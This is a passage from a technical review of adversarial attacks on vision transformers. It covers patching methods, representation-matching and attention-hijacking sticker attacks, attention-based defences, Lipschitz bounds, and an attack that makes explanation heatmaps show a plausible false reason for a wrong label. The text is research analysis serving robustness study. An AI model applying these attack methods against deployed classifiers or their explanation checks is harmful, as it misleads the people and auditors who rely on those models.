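
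Neuron importance multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient and adds up the products over the tokens:

$$I_j = \sum_i a_{ij}\,g_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at token $i$, and $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of an output, such as a class score, with respect to that activation. Their product, the neuron's importance, linearly estimates how far the output would fall if the neuron were set to zero. One backward pass gives the importance of every neuron, but a neuron can rank high even if the attack barely changed its activation. Suppose the activation is 2.0 on the clean image and 2.1 on the attacked one, with a gradient of 1 on both. The neuron's importance under attack is 2.1, of which the attack contributed only 0.1.

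Attribution patching avoids this by multiplying the gradient by the difference in activations between the runs, $(a^{\text{clean}} - a^{\text{adv}})\,g^{\text{adv}}$. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses it to find influential attention heads with two forward passes and one backward pass. The result is still a linear estimate, and it can miss a large change in where a head attends if the head's softmax is saturated, because the gradient through its attention scores is then almost zero.

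Activation patching replaces the estimate with an experiment. The usual measure is the difference between two class scores, here $D = s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{wrong}}$. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) sets out the procedure, which for an attacked image becomes:

1. Run the model on the clean image, store the activation of the chosen component and compute $D_{\text{clean}}$.
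2. Run it on the attacked image and compute $D_{\text{adv}}$.
3. Run it on the attacked image again, overwrite the component's activation with the stored one, let the later layers continue from there and compute $D_{\text{patch}}$.
4. Compute the share of the damage that the swap repaired:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patch}} - D_{\text{adv}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{adv}}}$$

If the attack lowers $D$ from 6 to −2 and restoring one head raises it to 4, the recovery is 6/8, or 75%. Copying all 197 tokens of the residual stream at any layer gives a recovery of 100%, because everything after that layer then runs exactly as it did on the clean image. The experiment is therefore informative only when it restores part of the stream, such as a single token or the output of one layer.

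Researchers can also copy activations from the attacked run into the clean run to test whether one component is enough to change the label. The result can differ from that of copying clean activations into the attacked run. If either of two heads can flip the label by itself, restoring one head in the attacked run does little to correct the label, but copying either head's attacked activations into the clean run flips it.

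### Attacks that aim at the representation

PGD raises the loss on the correct label. The attack in the main layer-by-layer study of ViTs works differently. It drives the image's representation, the vector that the network passes to a classifier, towards the representation of another image. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, define the loss for a target image $x_{\text{tg}}$ as

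$$L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|f(x) - f(x_{\text{tg}})\|^2, \qquad \nabla_x L = J^{\top}\left(f(x) - f(x_{\text{tg}})\right)$$

where $f$ computes the representation and the Jacobian $J$ holds the response of each of its numbers to each pixel value. The attacker lowers this loss by gradient descent on the pixels. No label or classification head enters the formula, so a successful match will mislead any classifier that someone later builds on the representation.

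Salman and colleagues ran the attack on ImageBind, a model whose image network is a ViT with 630 million weights and an output of 1,024 numbers. Matching a target representation took about 3,000 to 25,000 steps, depending on the step size. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but their representations were very different from the originals' and nearly identical to those of unrelated photographs. ImageBind's unmodified classifier labelled altered pictures of cats as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. It labelled altered pictures of a church, golf carts and a cauliflower as a boy with a tench. The attack also worked on several other transformers, including DeiT and Swin.

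Some images must share a representation, because an image has 150,528 values and its representation has only 1,024. Around any image, there are therefore at least 149,504 independent directions in which a small change leaves the representation the same, to a first approximation. The model is vulnerable in the other directions, where a tiny change moves the representation a long way.

Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, added PGD's projection step and attacked models for medical images. One model graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina with 81.3% accuracy. At a budget of 0.02 per value, its accuracy fell to 6.0%, and it gave the target's label to 76.4% of images. The altered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with their targets and only 0.34 with their originals. A model for skin images lost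 less accuracy, falling 22.8 points to 51.5% at a budget of 0.10.

On the retina photographs, raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.10 barely changed accuracy. The attack had already succeeded at the smaller budget and probably didn't need the larger one, so the flat accuracy is not a warning sign. The same representations supported 81.3% accuracy on unaltered photographs, so Shams and colleagues go too far in concluding that they are not semantically meaningful. Their experiments show that the ordering of representations by meaning breaks down under a deliberate search.

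### The perturbation in a ViT-B

Islam and colleagues, from the same Florida State University group, used this attack to trace a perturbation's effect through a ViT-B/16, whose 12 layers are numbered 0 to 11. They took five images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and gave each image a random target from another class. The attack stopped when the final representation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the target's and the altered image was within a Euclidean distance of 36 of the original, or after 2,000 steps. The paper doesn't state the pixel scale for that distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 36 allows an average shift of about 24/255, far more than the usual limits.

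For each of the 500 pairs, they computed the cosine similarity of the CLS tokens and of the patch tokens. They measured patch-token similarity at the output of each attention layer, at the output of each feed-forward layer, and in the residual stream after both. They also looked for neurons that mattered only under attack. For each patch, they ranked neurons in the attacked run by activation times gradient, selected the most important, and excluded those that were equally prominent in the clean run.

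| | Layers 0–2 | Layers 3–8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | Nearly the same as on the clean image | Drifts away gradually | Departs sharply and approaches the target's |
| Feed-forward output | 80–100% of patch tokens have a similarity above 0.8 | Diverges more than the other two | Diverges strongly |
| Attention output | 80–100% above 0.8 | Diverges gradually | Diverges strongly, with many tokens at low similarity |
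| Residual stream | 80–100% above 0.8 | Diverges gradually | Stays more similar than the other two |
| Neurons important only under attack | Few at every setting | 30–40% when each patch contributes its top 1% or more | Peak of 60–70% at the 2% setting, then a sharp drop at the end |

Islam and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers are the most susceptible, because neurons that are important only under attack spread earlier and further there than in the attention layers. By cosine similarity, however, the attention output stands out in layers 9–11, so the two measures differ on which component is most susceptible.

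They also suggest that the residual connections preserve some of the original information. Simple arithmetic may explain much of this, because a sum can change little even when a small term added to it changes completely. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it. If the attack turns the added vector by 90 degrees, keeping it at right angles to the stream, the layer's output has a similarity of 0 with its clean version, but the stream's similarity is still 100/104, or 0.96.

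The 60–70% figure is hard to interpret because Islam and colleagues do not say what it is a share of. If each patch contributes only its top 2% of neurons, no single patch can account for most of a layer, so the figure must be either a share of that small group or a total pooled over many patches. The share grows with the size of the group, which fits pooling, and pooling can produce large totals by chance. If 196 patches each picked 2% of the neurons at random, 98% of all neurons would be picked at least once. The attacked image also imitates an image from another class, and late neurons respond to class, so two ordinary photographs of different classes would also differ in their important neurons. Measuring that difference would help show how much of the 60–70% is peculiar to attacks.

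### Why late divergence does not locate the fault

Only the shape of the similarity curve between its two ends is evidence about the network. The attack fixes where the curve ends, so a low similarity there doesn't show that the late layers are the weak part of a ViT. A successful attack brings the altered image to a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the target, which is an angle of about 14 degrees. If the original and the target are 80 degrees apart, the altered image must be at least 66 degrees from the original, which is a similarity of 0.41 or less. The start of the curve is also fixed, because the CLS token begins as a constant and the change to the pixels is small.

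Even that shape doesn't single out any layer, because a network whose blocks all amplify the change equally can produce a similar curve. Suppose an attack first changes a token by 1% of its length, at right angles to it, and every block multiplies this relative change by 1.5. The similarity is 0.999 after three blocks, 0.994 after six, 0.93 after nine and 0.61 after twelve. Like the measured curve, it starts flat, declines gradually and drops sharply in the last three blocks.

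Late divergence also appears with ordinary PGD and in convolutional networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to count active features in a ResNet18. An SAE is a second network that represents activations using a few active features from a large dictionary, each of which is a direction in the activations. Under PGD, the number of active features rose by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 in the early layers and 2.8 in the last stage. However, PGD's objective is also at the end of the network, as in representation matching, so the choice of objective could still explain the late divergence.

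A better test is to change which layer the attack targets. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), which introduced the defence of that name, did this with a ResNet152 on CIFAR-10, using a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations) at each depth. When the attack targeted the full classifier at 8/255, the probability of the target class rose only in the very last layers. When it targeted the probe at a single layer, accuracy at that layer fell to zero, and the other layers were only partly affected. So where the damage appears depends on which layer the attack targets, and the earlier layers are vulnerable too. Zhang and colleagues broke the defence, showing that a single perturbation can still fool a combination of layers.

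Islam and colleagues also intervened on individual layers to test their defence, NeuroShield-ViT, which scales down the neurons flagged as important only under attack. Accuracy stayed near zero when they edited only the last layers, and improved substantially only when the edits extended back to layer 3. Editing layer 0 alone already gave high accuracy. They reasonably take this as evidence that a defence should act early, but it doesn't show that the vulnerability originates in the early layers. Removing the perturbation at layer 0 would restore the correct label even if all the amplification happened in layer 11.

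### What patching and circuits can establish

Patching can distinguish information the network uses from information that is only present. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on a grid and compared patching with linear probes. By the middle layers, a probe could decode the count from the CLS token with more than 90% accuracy, yet swapping in the CLS token from an image with a different count changed the answer only in the final layers. In the middle layers, probes decoded the count poorly from patch tokens, but copying one from a two-object image into the run on a one-object image made the model answer two. In the last layers, probes decoded the count accurately from the patch tokens, but swapping them had no effect.

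The pattern held in 20 image pairs. The task is artificial and involves no attack, but it shows that tracing an attack through the CLS token alone is risky, because patch tokens may already hold the change that will flip the label while the CLS token still looks normal.

Circuit methods extend patching from single components to the connections between them. Every layer's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a connection, or edge, is one term in that sum. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, define a circuit $C$ as a set of edges and test it by giving each component $v$ the input

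$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u} \left( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \right)$$

Here $r_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$, $x$ is an image that produces the behaviour under study, and $\tilde{x}$ is a version of that image without the cause of the behaviour. The indicator $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest. The method, Vi-CD, goes through the edges one at a time and discards each one that can be replaced with hardly any change in the class scores. For ImageNet classes, $\tilde{x}$ was the same photograph with the object cut out and the gap filled in. On a ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges kept nearly all of the accuracy on their class.

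Żukowska and colleagues also extracted circuits for typographic attacks on a version of CLIP. Suppressing the attack's direction along the circuit reduced the success rate of large overlaid words from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. Editing only early layers already helped, whereas the linear probes in *Dyslexify* began to detect the written word abruptly in the second half of the layers. The models differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the result from the counting task that a network can use information before a probe can detect it.

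However, a circuit isn't a unique explanation. When Vi-CD used different samples of images to find circuits for the same class, the circuits shared 60–80% of their combined edges. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the network, where several partly overlapping routes can do the same job.

For a description that people can read, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and links features in neighbouring layers. The importance of the link from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

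$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the score of the class relative to the average class and $u'$ is the feature's median activation. In one ViT-B/16 example, features for green colour in the early layers and round shapes in the middle ones lead to a feature for Granny Smith apples in layer 9. Averaged over circuit sizes, the selected features accounted for 94.1% of the class score in the supervised ViT, against 30.2% for random features. The method also found that the model used graffiti to recognise freight cars, and removing the graffiti feature reduced that dependence at almost no cost in accuracy.

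The method would need changes to be useful for studying attacks. It averages each feature over all tokens, which hides where in the image a change entered, and it captures attention only indirectly, through gradients. Whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct goes into an error term, which could include an attacker's change. A feature's location can also be misleading. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) found that the patch where a feature is most active is often not the patch that causes it to activate, because attention mixes information across the image.

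### The missing experiment on pixel attacks

No published study appears to copy clean activations into a ViT classifier's run on a PGD image. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes this kind of research on ViTs as emerging, and the circuit work on attacks has concentrated on written words. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies backdoors, which an attacker plants in a model during training. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) compares clean and adversarial images in models that process both images and text. It ranks SAE features by how differently they respond to the two kinds of image and uses the top ones to detect attacks, but a feature can respond strongly without affecting the output. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*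 (2025) examines pixel attacks on ViTs in terms of overlapping features, but does not use patching to trace the attacks from layer to layer.

Pixel attacks are well suited to patching because each attacked image comes with a perfectly matched original. Researchers who study object classes have to construct $\tilde{x}$ by cutting out the object and filling the gap, which may leave traces. A basic experiment would take 500 attacked images and restore the clean output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time. With 24 such layers, this would take 12,000 extra forward passes, far less computation than PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts on the same images. If restoring one layer gave a high recovery on most images, that layer would be a specific candidate for the source of the failure. If each layer gave a little recovery, the gradual amplification in the imagined network above would be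 the better model. Copying attacked outputs into the clean run would help reveal redundant routes that restoring a single layer misses.

Such a result would explain one set of perturbations, which the attacker optimised for the unmodified model. Any defence built on it would still need to be tested against an adaptive attack.

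## Testing whether attention is the weak point

Attention is an obvious candidate for the weak point because it is the only operation in a ViT that moves information between tokens, and an attacker can change its weights by changing the image. But the CLS token receives all its information about the image through attention, so every successful attack passes through attention, whichever component is at fault. A testable hypothesis is the narrower one that attacks succeed because they change the attention weights, and would mostly fail if the weights stayed as they were on the clean image.

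### How one key changes the weights

In a single head, let $s_{im} = q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{64}$ be the score that token $i$ gives to token $m$. Raising it changes the weight on every token $j$:

$$\frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial s_{im}} = A_{ij}\,(\delta_{jm} - A_{im})$$

Here $\delta_{jm}$ is 1 if $j = m$ and 0 otherwise. Token $m$ gains $A_{im}(1-A_{im})$, and the other tokens lose that amount between them, each in proportion to its own weight. An attacker who alters token $m$ changes both its key and its value. For small changes, the head's output for token $i$ moves by about

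$$\Delta o_i \approx A_{im}\,\Delta v_m + A_{im}\,\frac{q_i \cdot \Delta k_m}{\sqrt{64}}\,(v_m - o_i)$$

The first term applies the old attention weight to the new value. The second comes from the change in the weights, which pulls the output towards token $m$'s value. Only the second term matters for the hypothesis.

Small changes are a poor guide to large ones. Suppose a token gives five tokens the scores 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the attacker raises the last score:

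| Score of token 5 | Weight on token 1 | Tokens 2 and 3, each | Token 4 | Token 5 | Derivative for token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.063 |
| 2 | 34.8% | 12.8% | 4.7% | 34.8% | 0.227 |
| 5 | 4.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 91.5% | 0.078 |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.005 |

Extrapolation from the derivative in the first row predicts that a score of 5 would give token 5 a weight of 38%, but the weight is 91.5%. To raise the score by 5, the attacker needs $q_i \cdot \Delta k_m = 40$, so if the query has length 10, the key has to move 4 units in the query's direction.

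All 197 queries in a ViT-B/16 head are compared with the same key. If the queries point in different directions, moving the key towards one moves it away from others. If they lie close together, a single change to the key raises all their scores, and every token in the image then receives nearly the same vector, $v_m$, from this head. A 3 × 3 convolution can't do this because each output combines nine neighbouring positions with weights fixed in training. In each layer, an altered position therefore affects only its neighbours and can't increase its own weight. If the layers keep the grid at 14 × 14, a change in one corner needs thirteen of them to reach the opposite corner. Even if an attack controls one attention head completely, its effect is limited because the other heads and the residual stream still carry information from the original image.

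### Stickers that draw attention

Two groups built stickers to exploit this in early 2022. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) picked the 16 × 16 patch that received the most attention from the other tokens in the fifth layer, and changed its pixels without limit. The attack's loss combined the usual classification loss with the attention that the patch received in every layer. The paper compared DeiTs with ResNets of similar size on 2,500 ImageNet images, choosing the patch for ResNets by the size of its gradients.

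With the classification loss alone, one patch reduced accuracy to 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. The largest models had nearly equal accuracy, at 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152. Adding the attention term lowered DeiT-B's accuracy by only three more points, to 19.0%, and to achieve this Fu and colleagues had to remove the part of the attention term's gradient that worked against the classification loss. When they simply added the two losses, accuracy rose to 63.5%. Drawing attention to a patch is evidently a different goal from changing the label, and can interfere with it.

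The more interesting result came from limiting how far the attacker could change the pixels in the chosen patch:

| Largest change per pixel value | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| No limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |

The transformer was more robust to weak changes and less robust to strong ones. When the attacker could change 0.5% of the pixels, roughly one patch's worth, DeiT-S did worse than ResNet-50 if those pixels all lay in one patch (7.9% versus 24.0%) but better if they could lie anywhere (3.6% versus 0.2%). This fits the explanation that a takeover requires moving one key a long way, although Fu and colleagues did not test that separately. Which model is more robust also depends on the kind of sticker, since Bai and colleagues had found DeiT-S well ahead of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 when they pasted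 textures onto the image.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, offer a reason why the attention term had helped so little. They split the gradient of a head into the same two parts as above, one through the values and one through the attention weights. On a natural image, the part through the weights was typically about twenty times smaller. PGD therefore treats the attention weights as almost constant and works mainly through the values. The loss in *Patch-Fool* has the same problem because it uses the weights after the softmax, where the gradient may already be tiny. Lovisotto and colleagues instead raised the scores before the softmax:

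$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \frac{\bar q_j \cdot \bar k_{m}}{\sqrt{64}}$$

where $m$ is the token under the sticker and the bars mean that the queries and keys are scaled to an average length of 1. They combined this loss across all heads and layers with a smooth maximum, which lets the attack concentrate on the heads that respond most. A variant raised only the score from the CLS token.

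They also ran simulations to find when a takeover is easy. The attacker could alter one of many random tokens and had to make at least 95% of the queries give that token 99% of their weight. The change needed was smaller when the query and key matrices were larger, when the tokens had more dimensions, and when the tokens' average was further from zero. An average far from zero puts the queries in one cluster and the keys in another, so a single key can move into the queries' cluster and score higher than every other key. Trained models meet at least the first condition, larger matrices. The largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices, which is the most they can stretch a vector, was 0.8 in the first layer of an untrained ViT-B and 61 after training. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) gives a bound under which the weights move at most half as far as the scores, so any amplification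 must come from the matrices before the softmax.

For the main test, Lovisotto and colleagues put a 16 × 16 sticker in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images, where it covered exactly one of the model's patches:

| Attack (250 steps) | ResNet50 | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sticker | 80.6% | 85.0% | 82.0% |
| Classification loss | 55.1% | 13.5% | 36.0% |
| The same, plus attention from the CLS token | – | 2.6% | 33.7% |
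| Classification loss, with momentum | 49.0% | 3.1% | 16.8% |
| The same, plus attention from the CLS token | – | 0.1% | 13.1% |

Both transformers did much worse than the ResNet, although a sticker in the centre might have hurt the ResNet more. But momentum, which averages the gradient over several steps and has nothing to do with attention, hurt ViT-B almost as much as the attention term did, and it hurt DeiT-B much more than the attention term did. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture, so the difference between them must come from training.

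The clearest sign that a sticker can take over a model's attention comes from object detection. Lovisotto and colleagues tested DETR, a detector in which a convolutional network feeds its output to a transformer. They put a 64 × 64 sticker near the corner of 100 photographs, covering less than 0.64% of each, and tried to make the detector miss objects elsewhere. They excluded detections that mostly overlapped the sticker. On a version with a ResNet101, the usual detection score fell from 54.4 to 31.8 when they optimized the sticker with an ordinary loss, and to 2.1 when they added the attention term. It also fell to 2.1 with the attention term alone, which ignores the detector's output. The effect was less consistent in other versions. With a smaller sticker, the attention term alone did no better than the ordinary loss on two of the four detectors.

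These experiments show that drawing attention to a sticker can help an attack, but not how much of an ordinary sticker's effect depends on drawing attention. A stricter test would patch the attention weights from the clean run into the run with the sticker. If that restored the correct label, the changed weights caused the error. Otherwise, the error came through the value vectors.

### Attention attacks on general-purpose models

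An attacker who doesn't know the label can still disturb attention. Silva and colleagues altered every pixel slightly to make the last layer's attention map as different as possible from the clean image's. With a limit of 2/255 per pixel, this changed a ViT-B/16's predicted label on 86.4% of images. When the loss targeted the final representation instead, the attack succeeded on 97.9%, nearly as often as PGD.

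The 86.4% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the loss covers only attention between patch tokens, not the CLS token. In the last layer of a standard ViT, attention between patches cannot affect the label, because the label depends only on what the CLS token receives. The perturbation must have changed the label by disrupting earlier layers, and the change in the last layer's attention map was a by-product.

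Attacking attention worked better than attacking the representation on tasks that depend on where things are. In image captioning at 8/255, a standard measure of agreement with human captions fell from 1.29 to 0.08 under the attention loss and to 0.19 under the representation loss. The attention loss also did more damage to depth estimation and to segmentation, which labels every pixel. The outputs of those two tasks do depend on the patch tokens, so changes in last-layer attention can affect them directly.

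Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, studied stickers meant for clothing. They adapted a method for fooling convolutional person detectors, simulated folds in the fabric during optimisation, and attacked four ViT-B/16 models that they had fine-tuned to tell people from other objects. The stickers made the models miss between 40.0% and 99.97% of the people, depending on the model. Because the stickers covered 30–60% of the image and were not compared with a sticker of random noise, some of the misses may simply reflect how much of the person was hidden. The tests were also entirely digital. The results are a reason to worry about large stickers, but they are weak evidence about attention because the attack had no attention term. The wide range among models of the same size suggests that pre-training matters a great deal.

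### Whether spreading attention helps

If the danger is that one token takes all the attention, a model that spreads its attention over many tokens might be safer. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) make this argument for anomaly detection, where a model learns mainly from normal images and must find defects in products or tumours in brain scans. They define "attention degree" as the average number of tokens each token attends to. They sorted brain scans into five groups by the attention degree in the last layer and attacked them with PGD. The higher the degree, the less the attack reduced the model's ability to locate tumours. An adversarially trained model showed the same trend and had higher degrees overall. Comparing five groups of images can't establish a cause, because scans with widely spread attention may be easier for other reasons.

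Nafez and colleagues also give a derivation. Let the columns of $X$ be the tokens, $\hat X$ the tokens under attack, and $S$ the attention weights, so that the layer's output is $W_vXS$. If the attacker wants to change the output by $R$ and the weights change by $\Delta S$ along the way, the necessary change to the tokens is

$$X - \hat X = \underbrace{W_v^{+}\left(R + W_v\hat X\,\Delta S\right)}_{U}\,S^{+}, \qquad \|X-\hat X\| \le \lambda_{\max}(S^{+})\,\|U\|$$

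where $^+$ marks a pseudo-inverse and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. If every token attends only to itself, $\lambda_{\max}(S^+)$ is 1. If attention mixes the tokens it is usually larger, and Nafez and colleagues conclude that the attacker then needs a larger change.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the inequality gives an upper bound on the necessary change, and a claim of robustness needs a lower bound. The derivation also takes $\Delta S$ as given, although the question is how far an attacker can change the attention weights.

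Suppose a token spreads its attention evenly over 256 others and the attention weights stay fixed. Altering one of the 256 values then changes the output by only 1/256 of the alteration, but shifting all 256 values by the same vector shifts the output by that whole vector. Averaging therefore protects against a change in one place, and against scattered changes that cancel out, but not against coordinated changes to the whole image, such as those PGD makes.

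The experiments are better evidence than the derivation. Nafez and colleagues added a term to the training loss that raises small attention weights in the last layer, combined it with adversarial training at 8/255, and tested with 1,000 steps of PGD. Their measure is the chance that the model ranks a random defective image above a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. On a collection of industrial photographs:

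| Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, without the attention term | 89.3% | 60.7% |
| Adversarial, with the attention term | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| Adversarial, with five times the attention term | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| Ordinary, with the attention term | 94.7% | 12.9% |

The attention term added about ten points under attack, but only when combined with adversarial training. Without adversarial training, the attack reversed most of the rankings. When Nafez and colleagues switched to a sparse attention layer, in which each token can attend to only some of the others, the adversarially trained model fell to 51.7% without the term and 63.0% with it. That fits their argument, although a sparse layer differs in more than how widely it spreads attention. None of their attacks targeted the attention scores. An adaptive attack would add the loss of Lovisotto and colleagues to try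 to concentrate the attention again.

Theory gives some support for limiting how concentrated attention is. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) measure the spread of attention by its entropy, which is highest when all attention weights are equal. They prove that the lower the entropy an attention layer can reach, the more an attacker can change its attention weights. The lowest reachable entropy falls as the query and key matrices grow, which agrees with the simulation by Lovisotto and colleagues. However, the result applies to the attention map, and a large change in the map need not change the label.

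Spreading attention over more tokens can raise or lower its sensitivity to small changes in the scores. If one token has all the weight, the derivative of the softmax is zero. The softmax is most sensitive when two tokens have half the weight each, and it then passes on at most half of a change. If 197 tokens share the weight equally, it passes on at most 1/197. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on an attention layer's sensitivity that depends on how its weights are distributed, and finds it tighter than earlier bounds that used only the sizes of the weight matrices and inputs.

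An attacker may also try to spread attention. Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, perturbed images to raise the entropy of attention in every layer. They made the images on one transformer and tested them on others. Adding the entropy term raised the attack's average success rate from 76.0% to 79.9%, so high entropy on its own doesn't show that a model is robust. This doesn't refute *PatchGuard*, which trains the model to work with widely spread attention, whereas Zheng and colleagues force it on a model that has learned to concentrate its attention.

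### Attacks that need no takeover

The evidence that an attack can take over the model's attention comes mostly from stickers. A dense pixel attack needs to do this much less, because it already alters every patch, so it doesn't have to spread a change from one corner to the rest of the image. Even with fixed attention weights, coordinated changes to the value vectors add up in each head's output.

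The few available measurements support the same conclusion. Fu and colleagues found that PGD barely changed DeiT-S's attention maps from those on clean images, while their sticker changed them a great deal. The comparison used a budget of 0.003, less than one brightness level, so the result may not hold at 4/255. The twentyfold difference in gradients also suggests that PGD starts by acting through the values. Attention could still shift more later in the attack, because the attention weights can move much further than the first derivative predicts, as in the five-token example.

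The feed-forward layers may also be a weak point, because in the study by Islam and colleagues they diverged more than the attention layers in the middle of the network. This counts against the idea that attention fails first and causes the other layers to fail. It doesn't rule out attention, however, because each feed-forward layer receives whatever the attention layer before it has added to the token. A feed-forward layer could amplify a small error that attention introduced, and similarity scores alone can't separate the two contributions.

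### Why heatmaps are weak evidence

Papers on attacks often show an attention map that lies on the object in the clean image and elsewhere in the attacked one. This shift does not prove that the model failed because it attended to the wrong place. The map shows only the attention weights, while the output also depends on the values, and a late layer computes its weights from tokens that the attack has already changed. Attention also shifts without an attack. Gao and colleagues found that blur and noise made it more concentrated in early layers and more spread out in later ones.

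More elaborate heatmaps are designed to account for the whole computation. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from a class score and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer until every image patch has a share. Zheng and colleagues attacked these heatmaps. They computed the heatmap for the correct class on the clean image and marked the patches with the highest relevance. They then optimised a single perturbation, within a budget of 16/255, to change the label, spread the attention, lower the relevance of the marked patches and raise that of the rest. The cosine similarity between the heatmaps before and after the attack was close to zero in all the models they tested.

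In one example, an attack made a ViT-B classify a cup of espresso as "eggnog" and moved the heatmap from the dark coffee to the pale froth. Someone checking the model's decision would see a seemingly sensible reason for the wrong label. In another example, an attack without the heatmap term left a noisy, scattered map, which might have aroused suspicion.

The evidence from Zheng and colleagues doesn't fully support their claim that such explanations are fabricated. A similarity near zero shows that the heatmap changed, not that it looks plausible, and for plausibility they rely on selected examples. Their loss only moves relevance away from the original patches, without requiring the heatmap to fit the wrong class. The espresso heatmap might even show correctly where the wrong label came from, because the perturbation may have made the network respond to the froth as if it were eggnog. One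 could test this by replacing the froth with the same area from the clean image and checking whether the "eggnog" score falls.

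## Measuring which small changes the network amplifies

An attacker needs small changes in the pixels to become large changes in the class scores. The Lipschitz constant measures how much a function can amplify a change in the worst case. For a function $f$, it is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\| \le K\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. A small constant guarantees some robustness. Suppose $f$ computes how far the correct class's score lies above that of a wrong class, and the gap on some photograph is 8. The wrong class can't catch up unless the perturbation has a Euclidean length of at least $8/K$.

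### How amplification compounds

If a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, its constant is the matrix's largest singular value. When one layer follows another, their constants multiply. A layer with a residual connection computes $z + g(z)$, so if $g$ has constant $L$, the layer's constant is at most $1 + L$.

ViT-B/16 has 24 such layers, twelve for attention and twelve feed-forward. If each adds at most 0.2 times the change in its input, it amplifies the change by a factor of at most 1.2, and all 24 together can amplify it by up to $1.2^{24}$, or about 79. With $K = 79$, the photograph above is guaranteed to be safe against perturbations up to a length of 0.10. A perturbation that uses the full budget of 4/255 on every value has a length of 6.1, so the guarantee is far too weak to be useful.

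The true figure is probably much lower than 79. The change can grow that much only if every layer adds to it in exactly the direction it already has. If the additions were always at right angles to it, each layer would lengthen the change by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 0.2^2} \approx 1.02$, and the whole stack would lengthen it by a factor of only 1.6. Matrices can also cancel each other. Suppose one matrix stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks another to a tenth, and the next matrix does the reverse. Multiplying their constants gives 100, but together they leave every vector's length unchanged. The constant also covers every possible input, while an attacker has to start from a real photograph and stay close to it.

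Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is intractable, so researchers use upper bounds, which can be extremely high. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 145 million weights while limiting the size of its weight matrices. When it matched an ordinary model's accuracy of 39.4%, its bound was $10^{264}$. Yet its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Activation size isn't the same as sensitivity, but the small activations suggest the model operated far from its worst case. A version with a bound below 10 reached only 21.2% accuracy.

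Small networks with low bounds can still be robust. Newhouse and colleagues compared two simple networks that both labelled about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. As the attacks grew stronger, the network with a bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy than the one with a bound of 7,618.8.

### Measuring amplification at one image

For a particular image, researchers can measure the local Lipschitz constant, the largest singular value of the Jacobian $J$ at that point. The Jacobian of a large network is too big to write out, but the power method finds the value without it:

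1. Start with a random small change $v$ to the input.
2. Compute $Jv$, the change it causes in the output.
3. Compute $J^{\top}Jv$ with a backward pass, and rescale the result to length 1.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new $v$ until it settles.

The final $v$ is the small change that the network amplifies most, and the length of $Jv$ is the local constant. This direction may not be the attacker's best choice, because it may alter the output in ways that don't affect the label. The measurement also applies only to tiny changes, and the Jacobian may be quite different at a distance of 4/255.

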